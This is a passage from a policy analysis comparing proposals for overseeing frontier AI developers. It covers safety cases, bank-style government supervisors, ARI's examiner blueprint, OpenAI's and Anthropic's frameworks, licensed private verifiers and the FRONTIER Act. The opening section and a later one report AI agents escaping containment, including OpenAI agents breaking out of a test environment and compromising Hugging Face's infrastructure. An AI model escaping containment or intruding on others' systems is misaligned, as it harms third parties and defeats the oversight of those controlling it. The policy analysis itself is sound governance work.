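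1. Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. Events have strongly supported this. LawAI (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lead sponsors of state frontier laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
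2. Many safety practices are still new. This remains true. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors among the things that did not yet exist. It expected building them to take several years.
3. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. The evidence is mixed. The containment failures show that developers' expertise does not ensure reliable safeguards, but a government institute had a failure too. They therefore give little reason to think that officials would have designed better ones.
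4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Insiders have supported this. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether poor incentives favoured rules, because developers might abuse flexible principles, or principles, because developers might exploit gaps in rules.
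5. Regulators have limited expertise and information. Their expertise is still scarce, but they have more access to information than in 2024. California now receives incident reports, and the June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process that Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the first federal review framework for frontier models.
6. Regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is the least secure assumption, and the approach depends heavily on it. American meat inspectors could not tell whether plants had designed their safety plans well. In AI, Anthropic said officials had helped test its Fable model and assured the company that it was safe. The government then restricted the model on the basis of verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, according to Londoño (2026), in *The White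 House’s Approach to Frontier AI*.
7. Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues relied on these companies' large customer bases and market values. The Fable dispute partly supports them, because Anthropic shut the model down for weeks and then released it again with new safeguards. But such shutdowns also disrupt other businesses that rely on the model, and some of those may be much less able to cope.

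Schuett and colleagues thought a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions proved wrong. It would suit a world where adequate safety measures already existed, universities or others could improve them as well as developers could, and legal certainty was a priority. They did not think this described AI in 2024, but US nuclear regulation largely developed through a rules-heavy approach. The government's own experts wrote concrete rules, and regulators later moved towards principles.

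### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A regulator that enforces a broad principle needs a way to check whether a developer has met it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the developer write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Companies already use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The method emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough.

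The developer first describes the model, its safeguards and who will have access to it, then states a safety objective. In one illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model meets this objective, for example because it lacks the ability to cause such harm. Capability tests, forecasts and outside experts' reports supply the evidence. A reviewer examines the whole argument before a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, accepts or rejects it.

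When a regulator requires a safety case, it assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Suppose a developer has not tested whether its model could help someone disable a power grid. If the law only requires a fixed list of tests, and none covers power grids, the developer can release the model. With a safety case, the regulator can refuse approval because of the gap, without proving that the model is dangerous. This helps an agency with few staff, since the developer has to do the missing work.

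In a safety case, the developer must also explain why following its safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it set its capability limits where it did. But the burden of proof shifts to the developer in practice only if someone can reject the argument. SB 53 gives no official that power, so a safety case in California could inform a developer's decision but not bind it.

Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for their effectiveness, although most practitioners consider them effective. The objective in their illustration is an annual risk of one in ten million. Nobody can measure a risk that small by testing a model, so the safety case depends heavily on the reasoning that connects the tests to the conclusion. Regulators lack the expertise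 to check that reasoning.

It has also become harder to argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the simplest safety argument, now that models can exploit previously unknown software flaws. For more dangerous models, developers would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

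### The free-market case

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports industry-led safety work mainly because it fears the abuse of official power. Its policy analyst Juan Londoño argues that letting an agency decide when models are safe enough to release will probably lead to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. He thinks retaliation is especially likely because people can use AI to create speech.

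The Fable dispute is Londoño's main example. The White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's models. Anthropic said enforcing the order was so complex that it had to shut the models down. Nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño considers an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's "deeply flawed", but still thinks a process set up by Congress would be better than the White House's approach, because officials would have to publish reasons and companies could appeal. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also objected to the secrecy and described the arrangement as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime".

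Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks, limits regulators' powers and leaves room for industry-led development. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) argues that it should override state laws because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In a Washington Examiner article, Londoño warned that rigid rules could smother AI before people fully understand its benefits. Members of the incoming Congress want heavier regulation, but the president could veto it. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) presents this as an opening for a lighter law that still addresses the core concerns.

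The White House accord comes close to what Cato wants. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. Londoño had raised some of them in August about the government's unpublished testing framework (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, 2026). One was how the public would know that a model had no major misalignment and that people could keep it under control. Another was whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government approved the model anyway.

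These questions are difficult for Cato's position because a voluntary accord resolves neither. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Congress could also override state laws long before the evaluation methods for a federal system exist. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that this could leave a gap once the state laws are gone.

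Like Londoño, Schuett and colleagues think developers should take the lead on safety practices. But they want regulators to have plenty of discretion, because nobody can yet write good detailed rules, whereas Londoño sees official discretion as the main danger. The Fable dispute is good evidence that secret and improvised powers cause trouble, but it does not show that developers check themselves reliably.

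### Conditions for relying on developers

The authors who favour leaving most safety work to developers set several conditions:

- Officials can get the evidence. Schuett and colleagues call for information-sharing duties and investigative powers, and the Carnegie authors want fuller reporting of serious incidents.
- Officials can judge the evidence. They need enough expertise to recognise a weak safety case or framework, and Schuett and colleagues think they should eventually manage this without outside help.
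- Officials can make a developer change practices that fall short.
- Independent organisations test models and check developers' main claims. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also support independent testing, although they disagree about Washington's role, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.
- The systems outside close review pose smaller and better understood risks than those inside it.
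- Governments make the rules more specific as safety practices mature and regulators gain expertise.
- A statute limits what officials can demand, and they publish their standards and reasons. This is Londoño's condition, and the narrower those limits are, the harder it becomes to give regulators the discretion that Schuett and colleagues want.

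## The case for government examiners at the frontier

Supporters of government examination think a public official with legal powers should check developers' evidence about frontier models and make them change practices that fall short. They would leave smaller developers largely alone. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a government could watch each one closely even though it could never watch the whole industry.

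### How bank supervisors work

The idea of using government examiners borrows from banking. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, describes supervision as combining two powers. Public servants can gather information from a company outside any formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond to what they find. They can read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before they go on sale.

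In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them. They also meet regularly with people at the banks, from business specialists up to the board, and occasionally examine one subject in depth.

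Bank supervisors look first at how a bank identifies and manages its risks. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is misleading. An AI supervisor working this way might audit a developer's risk management, then try to repeat a safety test that had produced a surprising result. That would require access to much of what the developer's safety team uses, such as logs of the model's outputs and versions of the model without safeguards.

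Supervisors usually start with gentle measures, such as informal guidance. They may then require a change in practice, delay a product or begin formal enforcement, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) describes the relationship between banks and supervisors as sometimes cooperative and sometimes contentious. Both sides expect to deal with each other for years, so a bank that hides something risks a closer examination later.

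Tarullo (2026) points out that American banking agencies have made clear that informal guidance is not law, but have said little about how supervision should interact with binding rules. Banks have such rules, including capital and liquidity requirements that express in numbers how safe a bank should be. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so an AI supervisor would have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as whether a developer is managing it, which is more discretion than a bank supervisor needs.

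### When supervision is justified

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier developers meet this test. Rigid rules would soon be out of date, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Supervisors could watch for those risks and build expertise without restricting development before they had good reason to.

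The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

Government examiners could also see what developers do with models before the public hears of them, when the models can already cause harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. An examination just before public release might have come too late.

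Wills's third condition is the hardest to meet, because access to a developer's evidence does little for an official who cannot interpret it. Wills also warns that supervisors may defer to companies that could later offer them much higher salaries, use their discretion arbitrarily or obstruct useful products. Their mandate may grow until it distracts them from the worst risks, and the secrets they hold may attract hackers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests reducing the hacking risk by having supervisors inspect a model's internals at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy.

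### ARI's blueprint for federal examiners

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a detailed proposal for government examination, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The rules would apply to models that developers use internally as well as those they release.

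Under ARI's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons (such as biological and nuclear), cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results would require it to act, and when it would notify federal authorities. California already requires something similar, but under ARI's plan a federal regulator would also set minimum standards and could find a framework inadequate.

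The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' research, CAISI's analysis, independent studies and its examiners' findings. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. The regulator could relax technical requirements as the science improved, but could never lower the margin of safety. This rule would stop developers from loosening their commitments at will. It would be hard to apply to loss of control, though, because without an agreed way to measure that risk, nobody could easily tell whether the margin had shrunk.

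Federal evaluation teams would test each developer's models, and a separate federal team, which ARI bases on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developer's safety practices. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examining the developer's practices can reveal that it never ran the test.

Like Homewood and colleagues, ARI separates compliance from adequacy, and it uses the distinction to decide what the government may delegate. A private body could check compliance under official direction, because the published framework supplies a fixed standard. Adequacy judgements help determine what the next standards will require, so ARI considers them a matter of public policy that the government should never delegate.

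Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers, could take over some compliance checks in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work, because no healthy market of IVOs exists yet.
2. Government examiners continue to examine each developer in every risk area, and the developer also chooses an IVO for each area.
3. The developer chooses one IVO for each area, and the government assigns a second.

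The work would shift to IVOs only in areas where a designated official had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough qualified IVOs existed. ARI accepts that this might never happen and designed the plan to work without them. Other proposals would make licensed IVOs the main overseers.

With five developers and five risk areas, the government would conduct 25 examinations per round in phase one. In phase two, it would still conduct all 25, and IVOs would conduct another 25. Officials would get second opinions, but they would have more work because they would also have to inspect the IVOs' work. Their workload could fall only in phase three, when IVOs would do most of the compliance checks.

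Even then, the government would conduct a share of the examinations in every risk area. This would keep its examiners up to date and let them compare their findings with the IVOs'. ARI does not specify how large that share should be. If officials did only one examination in 25, they could lose the skills needed to take the work back, and the government would then struggle to use its power to end the delegation.

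ARI also wants to keep IVOs from depending on the companies they check. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no IVO could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from any one developer. IVOs and government teams would rotate between developers. An IVO might have limited protection from lawsuits while officials examined the same area, but would lose it as the public came to rely on its work. Passing an examination would not give a developer legal immunity.

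For dangers the standards had not anticipated, named senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model, or to recall it. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. A petition would keep the order in force while the court considered the case, but the order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

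ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because developers' frameworks must already state when they will stop. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI's plan would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the disagreement. Unlike an emergency order, this halt has no 72-hour limit, so an ordinary disagreement with an examiner could delay a model for longer. The plan also has fewer protections against misuse of this halt than against misuse of emergency orders.

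Developers would also send the regulator confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their AI research, including how much computing power AI systems used for autonomous work and how often people checked the results. They would have four business days to report a material change. ARI wants these reports because automated research could advance faster than the regulator can update its standards. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

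### OpenAI's mandatory evaluation

Two of the companies that would face such examiners published plans in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, released on June 2, calls for giving CAISI permanent legal status, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

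CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper" and would let developers use other testers too.

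A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, published under the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, concluded that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. Suppose CAISI has four teams, each evaluation takes one team 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the fifth model has to wait 30 days for a team, and its developer can release it on day 45, halfway through its evaluation.

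The institute suggested funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations, or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. In this example, 15 extra days would be enough. OpenAI's rule would instead remove the requirement when examiners were busiest, so a developer expecting an unfavourable finding could choose a busy month to submit its model.

Finishing on time would not stop a dangerous release either. OpenAI relies on publicity before release and liability for severe harm afterwards. The institute thought this could work for most of the framework but called it the weakest point for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. It also considered it legitimate to design the framework this way to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

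OpenAI would assign audits and some technical assessments, including those of powerful models used internally, to private organisations. The institute questioned the need to build this market from scratch. With roughly five frontier developers, it argued, government assessors might be faster to set up and more independent than firms that the developers pay. ARI would also use government assessors in phase one, though it expects the volume of work to eventually exceed the government's capacity.

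### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could worsen those risks, and to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

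Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous deployments. The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

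The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the proposal as testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. The framework is looser than that comparison suggests, because it does not require the agency's approval before each release.

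Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency's power that legislators could combine. One would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Another would require it to treat equally capable models alike. The strictest would let it act only on the four listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk.

That last limit would give the evaluator much of the agency's power. If the developer and its evaluator both thought a model was safe, officials who disagreed could act only after finding fault with the evaluator or the evaluation process. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also says a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would let the agency act on its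 own findings.

Suppose government testers find that a model can help disable a power grid despite its safeguards, but the developer disagrees. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer can publish the finding with its reply and release the model. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's plan, officials can stop the release only if the developer or its evaluator reached a similar finding, or if there is evidence that the evaluation was flawed. Under ARI's plan, the developer must delay the release.

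| | ARI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | At least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs | Developers of the most capable models | More than 10²⁵ operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year |
| Who examines the model | Government; IVOs may join later | CAISI, if it meets the deadline | Independent evaluator; possibly government later |
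| Who judges adequacy | Government | Developer, after CAISI's advice | Independent evaluator, with agency action for listed violations |
| Who can stop a release | Government, with court review of emergency orders | Developer | Agency or court, depending on the option chosen |
| State laws on frontier safety | States can set stricter rules | Congress overrides them | Congress overrides them only with an equally strong or stronger federal law |

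### OpenAI's request to Congress in September

OpenAI asked for more regulation in September, but not for a government power to block models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to notify other organisations if the models broke into their protected systems. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support.

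The June blueprint had already called for a mandatory evaluation. Lehane's largest change was to call for governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. But Lehane did not propose that an agency enforce those standards by blocking a release, and wrote that OpenAI itself would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed compulsory evaluation gates among the company's requests, but Lehane's post mentions such a gate only as OpenAI's internal practice for its Astra model.

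A few days later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. This was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. By then, Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

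*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on November 1 that OpenAI planned to return to the subject after those elections with proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. The proposals would move OpenAI much closer to ARI and Anthropic if a public agency could enforce the limits, but would leave its June position unchanged if developers enforced them on themselves.

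### What the companies stand to gain

Both developers have commercial reasons to prefer their own plans. OpenAI's plan would replace several states' frontier safety laws with one federal law and leave release decisions to the company. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's president also helps fund a political group that is trying to override state AI laws. Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

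In the September 9 post, Lehane had already argued that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups. Lehane added that public standards would reduce those laboratories' power, since they now largely write their own safety rules. That argument is persuasive, but in June the Institute for Security and Technology had doubted that OpenAI's plan would protect start-ups. It compared audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete at the frontier. OpenAI's blueprint does not specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.

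Anthropic would also benefit from rules that established companies can afford more easily than new competitors, and from limits on official discretion, given the government's restrictions on its Fable model. It addresses this concern about self-interest mostly through the proposal's design. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that shares the title of Amodei's essay, supports penalties that rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue. The framework gives compliant developers no legal immunity, and its revenue and spending thresholds exempt smaller firms. The proposal is harder to dismiss as self-serving because these rules could cost Anthropic a great deal. Legislators could still choose the weakest of the framework's enforcement options, and Anthropic says they could begin with a lighter approach.

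The choice of threshold also affects which companies face examination. Suppose a start-up earns $50 million in a year and spends $150 million on all its AI research, including training a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If at least $100 million of that spending goes to training, ARI's threshold would cover the company. Anthropic's would exempt it, although the start-up's model might be as dangerous as a larger competitor's.

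### Finding examiners and keeping them independent

The government might not need many examiners. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* estimates that only three to six American companies work at the frontier. Supervising them with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's were in 2014 would take 45 to 120 people. At $500,000 per person, a staff of 120 would cost $60 million a year. That is six times CAISI's current budget, but the Institute for Security and Technology estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for the agency.

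Qualified people may be harder to find than money. ARI wants dedicated funding and hiring authority, and suggests using a national laboratory's special pay rules. Wills adds that government can offer a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. OpenAI would copy the flexible hiring rules from the government's semiconductor programme, but the institute thinks these would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap.

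ARI is optimistic in arguing that the government can maintain the necessary expertise and will eventually run short only of capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. This weakens the case for relying on private examiners as much as the case for government ones.

The people best qualified to examine developers have often worked for them and may want to return. Wills proposes protections such as moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and having several agencies share the work. ARI also wants rotation and restrictions on moving between government and the companies. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that a dedicated team exists to build, and a long waiting period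 could deter the experts the government most needs.

Developers can also influence examiners by helping to design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and other experts on its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape the rules without writing the law. It would accept technical help from developers if a public body published the methods, had outsiders validate them and made the final decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing to bar industry money from the process of defining "safe" and "tested" but let companies pay for shared testing tools.

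### Overreach and delay

Officials with the power to stop a model could use it to punish a company or favour a rival. Anthropic would reduce this danger by narrowing the agency's grounds for action, while ARI relies more on statutory criteria, court review and the nine-year expiry date. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

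ARI also points out that the Trump administration already uses unspecified criteria to block releases. Refusing to create a legal power would therefore not keep officials out of release decisions. Even Londoño preferred a process set up by Congress to the White House's approach.

Examination could still delay useful models, including ones that help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's deadline limits the delay but accepts that some models will be released unexamined. ARI accepts longer delays when a safeguard is in dispute. Standing supervision could reduce the conflict between speed and scrutiny, since examiners who had followed a model through its training would have less to learn just before its release. They would need to start work well before the developer finished the model, which is another reason to hire them before giving them a deadline.

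## The case for licensed private verifiers

The government would have to recruit examiners from the same small pool of experts that developers hire from. Alternatively, it could decide what level of safety it wants, license private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check that developers reach it, and have officials judge the IVOs' work. Supporters expect IVOs to attract investors and engineers that a public agency could not, and to improve their methods as quickly as AI changes.

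### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated this idea for AI in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe two problems with existing approaches. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements. Industry can write those requirements, but it then makes value judgements that belong to elected governments, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring tool. A regulatory market would work as follows:

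1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
3. Every company in the market must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements for its clients, monitors them and can penalise violations.
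5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Companies can choose among private regulators that compete on cost and efficiency. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company would not need a different one in each. In theory, regulators cannot compete by being lenient, because each must achieve the same outcome to keep its licence.

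This safeguard works only if the government can measure the outcome. Counting works for car crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for a count to be useful. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance, so the government would probably see no difference between them.

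For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark rely on expert judgement instead. In their example, developers would have to hire a licensed company to try to get the developers' models to help with biological weapons. A government expert group would decide whether each testing company's work justified high confidence in the models' safeguards, and would update its requirements over time. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the results were valid, which would duplicate the testing companies' work.

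Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own experts and reliable funding. They expect oversight to be easier because an agency could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But this advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers. They also warn that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of private regulators. Their model therefore looks better suited to hiring tools, which many companies make and whose results officials can measure, than to frontier models.

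### Ball's private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, it would get a safe harbour that prevented victims from suing it for damages when customers misused its models.

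Dean Ball, a policy researcher, compares AI to the telephone network. People who lose money to phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse a fraudster's request, while a phone company has much less control over what callers say.

Developers would lose the safe harbour if they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from their own use of a model, for example if a model escaped a test environment and defrauded people. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full protection applies only to incidents that cause less than a set amount of damage, perhaps $500 million.

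Hadfield and Clark want the government to define the outcome. Ball would give the commission no broad power to make rules, and would have it judge applicants mainly on their technical ability to certify developers. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would therefore largely decide how safe is safe enough, although the commission could investigate them and revoke their licences.

To discourage leniency, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a verifying body's licence for negligence, every developer the body had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. Thomas points out that this peer pressure weakens when a body has few members, and Ball would allow small bodies for niche products. Ball calls the measure a "blunt instrument", and the commission might hesitate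 to use it if doing so would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this weakness in regulators with only one drastic sanction.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would write private verification into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

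The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
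|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
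| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO to assess continuously whether its safety work is adequate |

Much of this resembles state law. The annual audit, for example, is a compliance check like the one in Illinois. But a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California doesn't require. The under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no official does in California.

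### What the IVO does

The IVO would make the adequacy judgement that Illinois does not require of its auditors. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO's work covers models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended changes, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that response is good enough. If the IVO later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

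The bill does not directly require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. Developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports, but the bill leaves later regulations to determine when corrective action is compulsory. Unless those regulations were strict, a developer could answer every report on time, disagree with the IVO and keep its model on the market. It would have to do so publicly, because it must publish a redacted copy of each report.

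The IVO judges a developer's precautions adequate if they keep risk acceptable, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $100 billion. The developer would not have to add another safeguard under this definition, even if it would halve the danger for $1 million. A fixed limit, such as the one-in-ten-million annual risk in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, would rule the model out whatever its benefits.

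Under this definition, a private organisation has to weigh benefits to society against the possibility of mass deaths. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such value judgements. The FRONTIER Act gives private bodies the adequacy judgements that ARI would never delegate.

Officials would keep some control through licensing. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff, and the under secretary must find every element adequate before granting a licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence in any of these cases:

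- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the Act.
- A model that it verified falls short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

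The exception in the last case gives IVOs a good reason to report problems early. It might also tempt them to protect themselves by recommending every conceivable precaution, which would make their reports less useful.

The main penalty an IVO faces is losing its licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. The bill gives developers no such immunity, so a favourable assessment would not protect them from lawsuits, whereas certification would under Ball's scheme.

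These assessments might start late. Developers already in the top tier must hire an IVO within a year of the day the under secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work, so the duty would never begin if no suitable organisation applied.

### Emergency orders, state laws and the bill's prospects

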